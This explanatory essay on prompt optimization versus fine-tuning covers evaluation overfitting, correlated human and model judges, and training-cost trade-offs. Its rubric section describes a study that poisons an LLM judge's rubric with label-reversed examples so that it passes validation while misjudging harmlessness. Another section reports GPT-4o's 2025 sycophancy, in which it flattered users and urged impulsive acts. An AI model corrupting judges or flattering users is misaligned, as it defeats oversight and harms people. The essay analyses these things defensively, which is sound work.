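When the training and held-out averages agree, the analyst learns only that they agree, which reveals very little about the held-out data. When they differ, the noise hides the influence of any single example. This idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members. In the simulation with random data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and its estimates were accurate to within about the threshold.

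*The Generic Holdout* (2018) compares how many questions a dataset of n examples can support. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the number grows exponentially with n, because ln K grows slowly with the number of questions K. If each question depends on earlier answers and the analyst takes no precautions, the number grows only in proportion to n. With Thresholdout, the number of questions that reveal overfitting can grow with the square of n, and questions that don't reveal it barely count toward this limit.

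These growth rates are of little use for judging a test set of a few hundred tasks. Under the proof's conditions, answering 50 questions to within five points with a budget of one would require more than four million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their simulation worked with far less data, though it still used 10,000 held-out examples. Thresholdout also needs a comparable score on training tasks. With only 24 training tasks, the two averages would often differ by more than 0.04 through chance alone, which would soon use up the budget.

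The employee can still apply the principle by limiting what she learns from each held-out test. A colleague could run the test and tell her only whether the new prompt beat the old one by an agreed margin. She could also test only the version she intends to release and record how many times she has used the set. The shop gets 4,000 new conversations a week, so it can replace the test tasks regularly and use the old ones for validation. Most of the work is deciding what the right outcome was in each new conversation.

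## Overfitting to particular reviewers' tastes

Testing on new tasks won't reveal overfitting to a reviewer's taste if the same reviewer scores the results. Suppose the shoe shop's manager comments on every batch of replies, and he likes them short and cheerful. After ten rounds the prompt produces short, cheerful replies, and he gives high scores to its replies to held-out requests too. But a customer whose boots split in the rain may prefer an apology and an explanation.

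### Shared quality and personal taste

A simple model splits reviewer r's score for prompt version p into two parts:

$$s_r(p)=q(p)+t_r(p)$$

Here q is the score that reviewers in general would give on average, and t_r is this reviewer's personal deviation from it. Across versions, q has variance σ_q² and each reviewer's taste has variance σ_t². If R reviewers with independent tastes score every version, averaging their scores leaves q unchanged and divides the variance of taste by R. When the developer picks the version with the highest average, the expected share of its apparent gain that is shared quality is

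$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_t^2/R}$$

If shared quality and individual taste contribute equal variance to a reviewer's scores, shared quality accounts for 50% of the variance in one reviewer's scores. A version that one reviewer scores a point higher is then, on average, half a point better to everyone else. Averaging the scores of five independent reviewers raises the share to 83%.

Five colleagues who trained together and share an idea of good service help less. If the correlation between any two reviewers' tastes is ρ, the variance of their average taste is σ_t²(1 + (R − 1)ρ)/R, so they count as only

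$$\frac{R}{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, five colleagues count as 1.7. The table gives the share of the apparent gain that is shared quality, with equal variances.

| Reviewers | Independent tastes | Tastes correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 57% |
| 5 | 83% | 63% |
| 10 | 91% | 65% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 67% |

An unlimited supply of such colleagues is worth no more than two independent reviewers.

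Reviewers' taste has the same effect here as measurement noise has in the winner's curse, except that a larger validation set reduces only the noise.

The model assumes that quality and taste are additive, unrelated, and roughly normally distributed, and that there are enough tasks for other noise to average out. It also treats the versions as given. In a refinement loop, reviewers usually also say what to change, which pushes the next version toward their taste, so the real share may be lower. The most important assumption is that q measures quality. It captures only what reviewers have in common, so if nearly all of them like confident answers, confidence counts as quality in the model whether or not the answers are right.

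### How reviewers differ

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* found that reviewers' criteria differ depending on who the reviewer is. Such differences are less likely to cancel out over many outputs than random differences in taste. In each of two fields (nutrition and mathematics teaching), five experts, five lay users and five language models wrote criteria for chatbot answers. Dietitians set numerical limits, such as recommending only cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. Lay users asked for affordable food, plain language and bullet points. The models mostly restated what the prompt already asked for.

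Some criteria contradicted each other. A dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index", while a model's criterion called for explaining how refined grains relate to it. A teacher wanted hints to stop after the first step, while a model's criterion called for a breakdown of the next steps. A prompt can't satisfy both sides, so iterative refinement will fit it to whichever reviewer happens to be giving feedback.

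The groups became more alike after reading the same outputs. In nutrition, the dietitians at first wrote no criteria about visual formatting, while lay users averaged 1.8. After reading three answers, the dietitians averaged 1.4 and the lay users 1.6. The dietitians' average for criteria about understandable wording also rose from 0 to 4.2, more than twice the lay users' 1.8. All three groups wrote criteria about features that the answers already had. Reading the same outputs may therefore make reviewers' tastes more correlated, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The groups were small. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and had minimal instructions, so current models might write more specific criteria.

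People disagree with each other partly because their own choices are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose which of two chatbot responses they would rather receive. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

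If each choice matches the person's settled preference with probability p, two choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.68 gives p = 0.8. Two people with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time, so 68% is a better baseline for human agreement than 100%.

Three raters in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, agreed on the preferred reply 57.6% of the time on average, with rates of 62.6%, 61.2% and 49.1% for the three pairs. The pair that agreed least also differed most in age, sex and mental health history, but three raters are too few to show that this was the reason. The average is about ten points below the 68% yardstick. Differences in taste could explain the gap, although the yardstick comes from other people and other conversations.

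*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that seven people comparing pairs of stories by frontier models often disagreed because they weighted qualities differently, for instance putting clarity of narrative above emotional immediacy or the reverse. The paper describes its groupings of annotators as exploratory. Removing any one annotator changed the overall win rate by at most 4.1 points, which the paper cites as confirmation that no single annotator drove the result. But if all seven judged the same number of pairs, a 4.1-point change means that one person's win rate was about 25 points from the average. A developer who had relied on that person alone could have reached a very different conclusion.

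Reviewers' shared taste can matter less for an agent than for a story, because some of an agent's behavior is a matter of fact, such as whether a refund agent looked up the order. Taste still affects how reviewers judge the tone of the agent's reply and how much it should explain.

### Why nine judges can count as two

Model judges are reviewers too, and it is easy to add more of them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much adding judges helps. Nine models from seven families labeled 1,000 sentence pairs by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge's answer as an error if it differed from the human majority.

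The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By Leslie Kish's formula above, the nine judges count as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On this and two similar datasets, the judges counted as 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while the same calculation for human annotators gave 4.0 to 5.8.

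In the quality-and-taste model, if quality and taste have equal variance, 69% of an apparent gain reflects shared quality with 2.2 effective reviewers, compared with 90% with nine independent reviewers. This is only an illustration, because errors on sentence pairs may correlate differently from tastes in prompts.

Using more capable judges doesn't solve the problem of overfitting to particular reviewers' tastes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs. The models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as between judges from the same company (0.40). The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open model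 was only 0.07. A small model is therefore a more independent check, though the ones in the study were right only about two thirds of the time.

Hossain and colleagues also show that a panel can make a result look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of outputs, a developer has 1,000 votes but only 100 pairs. In one category of pairs, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of simulated panels, while a test that counted each pair once found one in 52%.

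### Gains that survived a change of judge

If a prompt scores well only because it suits one judge, its advantage should shrink when another judge scores it. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* on PDO, an optimizer that searches for prompts without using correct answers. PDO runs two prompts on the same inputs and has a judge pick the better output each time. It concentrates on comparisons whose result is still uncertain and periodically rewrites the prompt that beats the most others.

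In the question-answering experiments, Llama 3.3 was both the judge during the search and the final scorer. Wu and colleagues therefore took ten prompts from PDO and ten from SPO, a simpler optimizer that also relies on a judge. They had four other models score the prompts' saved outputs from 1 to 5 against reference answers.

| Judge | PDO | SPO | PDO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (original) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
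| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

PDO stayed ahead with every judge, and its average lead with the four new judges was 0.15, or 83% of the original. Ten graduate students also blindly compared the two optimizers' outputs on 20 examples where Llama had scored them differently. On average, 87% of the students preferred the output that Llama had scored higher. This check is small, but people provide a more independent test than another model does.

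However, both optimizers had searched with a Llama judge, so any taste they shared would cancel out of the comparison. The re-scoring shows that PDO's lead over SPO was mostly real, but not how much either improved on an ordinary prompt. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that PDO optimizes for what the judge scores as good and may favor a style the judge rates highly.

*ConceptMix++* (Gan, Tinaz and colleagues, 2025) optimized prompts for image generators, whose images had to meet a list of requirements such as four cows with a glass texture. GPT-4o normally guided the search for prompts and gave the final score. As a check, a much smaller model, InternVL3-8B, provided the scores and feedback during the search, and GPT-4o still gave the final score. The table shows the share of images that met all five requirements.

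| Image generator | Starting prompts | Search guided by GPT-4o | Search guided by InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 0.292 | 0.419 | 0.386 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.226 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Playground v2.5 | 0.117 | 0.199 | 0.197 |

With InternVL3-8B as the judge, the search achieved 91% of the original gain. If half of that gain had come from fitting prompts to GPT-4o's peculiarities, much more than 9% of it should have disappeared, unless the two models share those peculiarities. GPT-4o apparently still wrote the revised prompts, so the check replaced it only as the judge.

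These are good results for prompt optimization, and the deep-research agent's gain held up in a small check with another company's judge. But in all three cases the judges had something definite to check, such as a reference answer, a list of requirements or a citation. The results are weaker evidence about prompts tuned for warmth or elegance, where judgments depend more on taste.

### Rubrics that pass validation but change a judge's preferences

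A judge's taste depends on its weights and its rubric, the written standard it applies. Developers often edit rubrics and check the edits by measuring how well the judge then agrees with human choices on a benchmark. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that an edited rubric can pass this check while the judge gets worse on another dataset.

Ding and colleagues produced such rubrics deliberately. They gave a model two sets of examples that the judge (Qwen3-14B) had supposedly got wrong, and told it to improve the rubric. The first set contained real errors from the benchmark. The second contained examples from a different dataset that the judge had got right, but with the labels reversed, which the model wasn't told. Among the resulting rubrics that did at least as well as the original on benchmark validation data, they picked the one that did worst on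 the other dataset. They also tuned a rubric on the benchmark alone, which is closer to what an honest developer does.

The table shows how often the judge agreed with people on unseen examples. Each cell gives the benchmark first and then the other dataset.

| Subject and dataset pair | Original rubric | Tuned on the benchmark only | Deliberately shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Real | 72.8% / 61.9% | 73.8% / 60.4% | 73.2% / 52.4% |
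| Helpfulness, Ultra-Creative | 72.8% / 59.1% | 73.8% / 58.2% | 72.1% / 54.5% |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF-RMB | 68.6% / 82.6% | 72.2% / 85.0% | 70.6% / 54.7% |
| Harmlessness, Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 67.4% / 69.8% | 68.7% / 65.1% | 69.1% / 62.7% |

The largest drop, 27.9 points, left the judge little better than chance at choosing the less harmful response, even though its benchmark score had risen. Ordinary tuning did much less damage, lowering agreement on the other dataset by 0.9 to 4.7 points in three cases and raising it by 2.4 points in the fourth. A careless developer therefore risks losing a few points, but a company that accepts rubrics from outsiders faces a more serious risk.

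Reading the rubric may not help, because people and two models tended to prefer the shifted rubrics to the originals in blind comparisons. In one example, the new rubric favored brevity, so the judge chose a bare answer over one with a useful explanation.

Changing the judge while keeping the rubric doesn't reliably help either. On SafeRLHF-RMB, the same shifted rubric lowered Gemma 3 from 82.2% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-V3 from 73.1% to 54.3%. A majority vote of three judges reduced Qwen's 27.9-point loss only to 25.7 points. Adding a second benchmark to the validation roughly halved the loss on Ultra-Real, from 9.5 points to 4.3, but didn't reduce it on SafeRLHF-RMB.

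Fine-tuning can put this altered taste into a model's weights. Ding and colleagues trained some models on choices the judge made under the shifted rubric and others on choices made under the original. On the dataset the shift had targeted, an outside judge preferred the models trained under the shifted rubric only 40% to 42% of the time. These models also lost when training and testing used only benchmark data, where the first judge's accuracy had looked fine.

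### GPT-4o and short-term approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI made the update by training the model's weights, and no reviewer edited a prompt.

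OpenAI trains its models with RL on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

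Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive results, which it now says was the wrong decision.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

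More reviewers would not have prevented this. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so R was enormous and individual tastes should have averaged out. But many users share a taste for agreement, which people tend to like when they get it, even if it serves them badly later. In the quality-and-taste model, such a shared preference counts as quality. New users didn't expose the problem either, because OpenAI measured their approval much as it had for training. The warning came from people who judged the model by a different standard.

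OpenAI has since said it will treat personality and behavior problems as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers look good. That seems right after this episode, though OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. The accounts also give no figures for the separate effect of the thumbs signal, so how much it contributed is uncertain.

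### Keeping a reviewer's taste out of the prompt

The most direct remedy is to keep some reviewers out of the tuning, as developers do with some tasks. These reviewers see neither earlier versions nor anyone's comments, and they compare the old and new prompts without knowing which is which. Their average judgment gives an unbiased estimate of the gain for the people they represent. The shop should recruit them from its customers instead of the manager's team, because colleagues may share his taste. Once their comments influence a revision, they are part of the tuning, and the next test needs new reviewers.

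The estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose personal taste shifts a reviewer's comparison of two prompts by about one point in either direction. With three new reviewers, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points, and the shop would need about 16 reviewers to reduce it to half a point.

Written criteria help when someone writes them before reading any outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* recommends involving experts at that stage, and again after the outputs are available if the budget allows. This limits criteria drift and gives the manager a standard to check his own reaction against. But criteria also reflect their author's taste, and every judge that uses them will apply it. A useful judge swap therefore changes both the rubric and the model, and keeps the new judge out of the search. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples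 to measure each judge's accuracy and find mistakes that several judges share. For the shop, these examples could be a hundred conversations that customers have rated.

Developers should also report how much reviewers disagreed, since an average of 7 out of 10 could mean that everyone gave a 7 or that half gave a 10 and half a 4. In the second case, the shop may be better off with two settings than with one compromise. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study with 2,296 annotators, suggests that automatic scores are a poor guide when people disagree. In one analysis of the responses that annotators disagreed about most, average human scores correlated at no more than 0.34 with several kinds of automatic score, including judges' ratings. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because an average means less when annotators disagree.

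### When one person's taste is the target

Some agents are supposed to fit one person. If an agent drafts a lawyer's emails, the prompt should capture her taste, and a panel of strangers would make it worse. For these agents, the target in the model becomes q + t_r, so taste counts toward the real gain. OpenAI similarly concedes in its shorter account that a single default personality can't suit every user, and points to instructions that users write themselves.

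This reply is correct for tone, length and layout. But the lawyer's preferences don't affect facts such as the date of a hearing, so the agent still needs accuracy tests that don't depend on her approval. Her choices will also be somewhat inconsistent. If each choice has an 80% chance of matching her settled preference, as the repeated comparisons suggest, the majority of five independent choices between the same two prompts has a 94% chance of matching it.

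She may also approve of things she later regrets, as ChatGPT's users did with flattery. She could check for this by reviewing the emails again a month later, when she knows how the recipients responded.

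## Task performance and cost compared with fine-tuning

The best-known comparison between editing prompts and training weights tests GEPA, which edits prompts, against GRPO, which trains weights. Agrawal and colleagues ran both on Qwen3 8B, an open model with about eight billion weights. They report that GEPA scored 6 percentage points higher on average, and up to 20 points higher, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. In the table, the HoVer task is to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for every task.

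| Task | Test questions | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's lead, points | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 300 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | +19.0 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 300 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | +13.7 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 221 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | +5.2 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 294 | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | +2.7 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | about 123 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | +0.7 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | −6.0 | 1,839 |
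| Average | | 45.2 | 49.0 | 54.8 | +5.9 | 3,937 |

GEPA's average score is 12% higher than GRPO's in relative terms. Over 90% of the total lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks that involve searching for documents. The two methods are roughly even on mathematics. GEPA leads by about one question on LiveBench-Math, and GRPO leads by six points on AIME, which is fewer than two of that test's 30 problems (each attempted five times).

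The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, compared with GRPO's 24,000. But there was no way to know at that point that the search should stop, and it went on to use 3,593. Comparing full budgets, GEPA still used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. IFBench is also an odd task for measuring efficiency, because GRPO finished slightly below the untrained model on it.

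### How strong the GRPO baseline was

GRPO ran for 500 steps, each with four tasks and twelve attempts per task. It used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues tried several learning rates and other settings by hand. They also compared GEPA with full fine-tuning on a simpler version of HoVer and found a similar gap, so LoRA probably doesn't explain the gap.

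GRPO may have had too little training. Agrawal and colleagues describe accumulating gradients over 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500 training steps, GRPO changed the weights only 25 times. Stopping at a fixed budget doesn't show that GRPO had finished learning, and they note that other recent work uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA, which seems more consistent with too little training than with having reached its limit.

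GEPA also got more information from each rollout, because it used written feedback while GRPO received a single number. Both methods began with the same sparse prompts. GEPA could add the missing details directly, while GRPO had to compensate for them through trial and error. A developer who planned to use RL would presumably improve the prompt first, but the paper doesn't test GRPO with an improved prompt.

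*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends that such comparisons separate how efficiently a method searches from which behaviors it can reach at all. GEPA's results are good evidence that it searches efficiently, but they provide much less evidence about whether a prompt can produce the same behaviors as training.

### Longer training and larger models

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) write that prompt optimization alone typically cannot match the gains from updating a model's weights. Lakshya Agrawal, GEPA's first author, is one of this later paper's three lead contributors. The team tested predicting a program's output, mathematics, and a harder version of HoVer. They again worked mostly with Qwen3 8B, but continued RL until the score stopped improving or training reached step 1,500. GEPA's advantage over RL therefore seems to depend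 partly on when the RL run ends.

The best evidence on larger models comes from *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026). The paper used DeepSeek-v3.1, which has 671 billion weights, for competition mathematics, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for questions that require a search engine. Its prompt-only method resembles GEPA. The last column is for E-SPL, the paper's method for changing prompts and weights together.

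| Test | Prompts only | RL only | Both (E-SPL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.3% | 56.3% | 60.6% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 48.6% | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| BeyondAIME | 40.0% | 38.8% | 45.1% |
| Search questions | 34.0% | 44.2% | 48.6% |

Before any tuning, DeepSeek-v3.1 scored 48.6%, 39.3% and 36.5% on the three mathematics tests, so prompts and RL each helped, by similar amounts. RL did much better than prompts did on the search questions, the opposite of GEPA's result on HotpotQA, although part of the search data also came from HotpotQA. The starting prompt used here may explain some of the difference, since it already laid out a search procedure with a worked example.

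The search test had only 64 questions, though. If the two methods disagreed on 30% of them, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so a 10-point lead is only suggestive. Most of the results also come from a single training run, and the training sets were small (196 problems for search).

Other recent tests of GEPA did not include an RL run for comparison, but they show how much its results vary. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. A hand-improved prompt gained 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

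*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to search for a prompt that would make Qwen3 8B endorse a user's actions when people would and withhold endorsement when they wouldn't. GEPA used about 8,000 scored outputs and found no prompt better than the original. The validation set had 1,000 examples, which left room for about seven full evaluations of new prompts, so a longer search might have found a better one.

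None of these studies covers agents that work on one task for hours, where rollouts take a lot of compute and a single reward gives little information about what went wrong. Reading traces, as GEPA does, should help most there, but that is a guess.

### What favors each method

Prompt refinement should do better than fine-tuning when the agent lacks something that a person could tell it. GEPA's best prompt for MATH-500 included instructions to put only the final answer in the answer box, to prefer exact values to decimals, and on how to mark a multiple-choice answer. The model could already do all of this but hadn't been told to. The shoe shop's missing rule about exchanges is the same kind of problem.

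Judging when to endorse someone's action is harder to put into an instruction. "Be less agreeable" would improve some replies and make others worse, which may be why GEPA produced no improvement.

Zhang and colleagues call the first kind of knowledge declarative and the second procedural. Suppose RL under an old prompt s_old changes the weights from θ to θ′, and an optimizer then looks for a new prompt s_new that makes the old weights behave like the trained ones. Whatever difference remains,

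$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid\theta,s_{\text{new}})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\theta',s_{\text{old}})\big)$$

is procedural. (D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) They say these terms describe an intuition and not something they measured. They also found it hard to predict which method would help more in a new domain.

Training works best on a skill that the model has but uses unreliably. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) concludes that GRPO makes a model reliably solve problems that it originally solved only occasionally. The shop's agent, which sometimes miscounted the days since delivery, might benefit from such training.

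A skill that the model almost never shows is a problem for GRPO because of what *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its one blind spot, groups of attempts that all get the same score. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the model succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

GRPO can learn from a group of attempts only if some succeed and others fail. With twelve attempts per group, the chance of this is 93% when the model succeeds a fifth of the time, 11% when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and 1.2% when it succeeds once in a thousand. In the last case, GRPO needs about a thousand attempts for each group it can learn from.

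Written feedback can help even when every attempt fails. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on a puzzle that involved finding a path between two points in a network, which Qwen almost never solved. With RL alone, the score stayed near zero for about 250 steps. When they combined RL with GEPA, which used written feedback on where each path went wrong, the score began to rise at around step 50. The early prompts solved only a few puzzles, but those successes gave RL something to reinforce.

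The data a developer has also matters. RL can reuse a small set of tasks many times. For example, with 150 HotpotQA training questions, 24,000 rollouts come to 160 attempts per question. A developer without example replies can also fine-tune the model to imitate its own successful attempts. *Is it RL or Data?* compared this approach with GRPO on the same training problems, and GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher. Unlike imitation, which ignores failed attempts, GRPO also makes them less likely.

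A prompt optimizer is the obvious first choice when there are a few dozen tasks and the scorer returns explanations with its scores. RL has more room to improve on the optimizer's results if there are thousands of tasks, rollouts take little time or compute, and the model gets a fair share of the tasks right.

### Changing the prompt and the weights together

A developer can combine the two methods. In E-SPL, each training step uses ten problems and three system prompts, and the model attempts every problem five times under each prompt. RL compares each attempt with the others for the same problem and prompt, and updates the weights. The same attempts also show which prompt did best. Raw scores from different steps aren't comparable because the problems and weights change, so E-SPL uses only the prompts' rankings within each step. It turns these into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating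 players from match results.

A frozen copy of the original model then reads successful and failed attempts under the best prompt and proposes at most two edits per problem. It merges these into one revision, which joins the pool of prompts. Because E-SPL reuses the rollouts from RL, the prompt search adds only about 20% to the time per step.

E-SPL had the best score on all four tests. It made three times as many attempts per problem as the RL-only runs, but tripling RL's attempts raised its score by only 0.5 points on HMMT and 0.4 on BeyondAIME. The gain on BeyondAIME is the most convincing because three E-SPL runs averaged 44.8% with a standard deviation of 0.4, compared with 39.2% for RL with the same number of attempts. Evolving the prompts first and training afterwards gave 58.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 60.6% for doing both at once. The difference is less than one problem out of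 30, so developers who find it easier to do one after the other may not lose much accuracy.

Tiwari and colleagues alternate between GEPA and RL, running a new prompt search after every six training steps. Their method reached the best score of RL alone in a third of the steps on program outputs and on HoVer, and in about 70% of the steps on mathematics. They also fitted curves to estimate where each method would level off, and the combined method's estimated ceiling was higher on all three tasks, for example 25.0% against 17.3% on HoVer.

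They then separated the effects of the prompt and the weights by testing the trained weights with the old prompt and the original weights with the new one. On HoVer, the new prompt alone scored 10.6%, the trained weights alone 11.6%, and the two together 21.2%. On mathematics, almost all of the gain from 20.0% to 47.2% came from the weights. The figures for weights alone probably understate what RL can do, since the model was trained with the new prompts but tested without them.

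Earlier methods coupled prompt optimization and weight training less tightly. BetterTogether (2024) alternates supervised fine-tuning with prompt optimization, and a 2025 method called multi-module GRPO optimizes the prompts once and then trains the weights. Agrawal and colleagues used the multi-module GRPO code, without its prompt step, as their GRPO baseline for systems with several modules. *P^2O* (2026) uses GEPA inside GRPO training for hard problems on which all of a model's attempts get the same score.

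### Moving a prompt into the weights

A model trained by E-SPL still needs its evolved prompt to perform at its best, so the developer pays for both the training and the extra text. Distillation can remove the text. It trains the model to behave without a prompt as it behaved with one. For the shoe shop, it would work like this:

1. Collect several thousand customer requests, covering ordinary cases and the rare ones that the prompt has rules for. They don't need correct answers.
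2. Run the agent on them with the full prompt, and save its replies and tool calls.
3. Discard the rollouts in which the agent broke the rules, so that the model won't learn its own mistakes.
4. Delete the prompt from the saved rollouts, leaving the customer's messages, the tool results and the agent's output.
5. Fine-tune the model to produce the same output from this shorter input.
6. Compare the new model without the prompt and the old model with it on held-out requests, including requests that have nothing to do with refunds.

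If the vendor allows only ordinary fine-tuning, step 5 is imitation of the saved text. A developer with access to the weights can match the probabilities of every possible next token, which carries more information per example. The training then minimizes

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid s,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where s is the prompt, x the customer's request, y_{<t} the output so far, θ₀ the original weights and θ the new ones.

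The new model is trained to imitate the prompted one, so it is unlikely to do much better. Tiwari and colleagues tried a simple version of this, repeatedly moving GEPA's improvements into the weights, and its performance leveled off below that of their combined method.

Some text should also stay in the prompt. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, an employee can change one number in the prompt, but changing a distilled rule requires more training. Zhang and colleagues suggest moving a principle into the weights only once the model follows it habitually, which a developer can check with an ablation.

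### When training pays for itself

Suppose distillation removes T tokens from every call, the price of input is c per token, and training costs F more than tuning a prompt. With caching, the shop pays only a fraction r of the normal price for repeated text; without it, r is 1. The number of calls needed to recover the cost of training is

$$N=\frac{F}{T\,c\,r}$$

*Reinforced Agent* (2026) gives a realistic value for T. GEPA lengthened the prompt of a model that reviews tool calls from 358 to 1,599 tokens, an increase of 1,241, and raised the model's scores in two test categories by 1.5 and 2.8 points. The table also includes a case where distillation removes 20,000 tokens from a very long prompt.

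The prices are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic: $1 per million input tokens, a 90% discount for cached text, and $5,000 for training, including staff time to prepare data and test the result. The shop has 4,000 conversations a week, each with six model calls.

| Tokens removed | Caching | Saving per call | Calls to break even | Weeks for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,241 | No | $0.00124 | 4.0 million | 168 |
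| 1,241 | Yes | $0.00012 | 40 million | 1,679 |
| 20,000 | No | $0.02 | 250,000 | 10 |
| 20,000 | Yes | $0.002 | 2.5 million | 104 |

Caching multiplies the break-even point by ten, so the shop would need 32 years to recover the cost of removing GEPA's additions. A company with a thousand times as many conversations would need less than two weeks.

The formula leaves out several costs, such as the higher price per token that a vendor may charge for a fine-tuned model. If each call also contains 5,000 tokens of conversation and tool results, a 50% surcharge on those tokens adds $0.0025 per call. This is more than the saving in every row except the third, so training never pays for itself in the other rows.

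A prompt can also change how much the model writes. On MATH-500, GEPA's longer prompt cut the average response time from 65.9 to 45.8 seconds, while the deep-research agent's token use rose by 32% after optimization. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, so a change in output length can affect the total cost more than the length of the prompt does.

Fine-tuning pays off faster if it lets the shop use a smaller model. Suppose the large model reads 1,599 tokens of prompt and 5,000 of conversation, and that after fine-tuning, a small model at a fifth of the price can do the same job with the original 358-token prompt. The shop would then save about $0.0055 per call without caching and break even after 38 weeks instead of 168. This only works if the small model is as good, which the shop would have to test.

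A prompt search costs little compared with fine-tuning. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 on GEPA's searches for all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, or about $14 per task. Most of the expense of tuning a prompt is the labor of choosing tasks, building a scorer and reading traces, much of which fine-tuning also requires.

### When the base model changes

If the shop switches to a new base model every year, it has to recover the cost of training within 52 weeks, which it would do only in the third row of the table and the small-model example. It would then have to repeat the training and the tests, because LoRA weights trained for one model don't fit a different one. It could keep its tasks, scorer and example replies, which are often the expensive part.

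A prompt can at least be used with the new model unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B and used them with GPT-4.1 Mini. These prompts raised its average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2-point gain from prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. On HoVer the transferred prompts did slightly better than those tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini, but on the two mathematics tests they kept only about 28% of the gain. Instructions about what a task requires seem to transfer better than advice on how to reason, though six tasks and one pair of models are weak evidence for a general rule.

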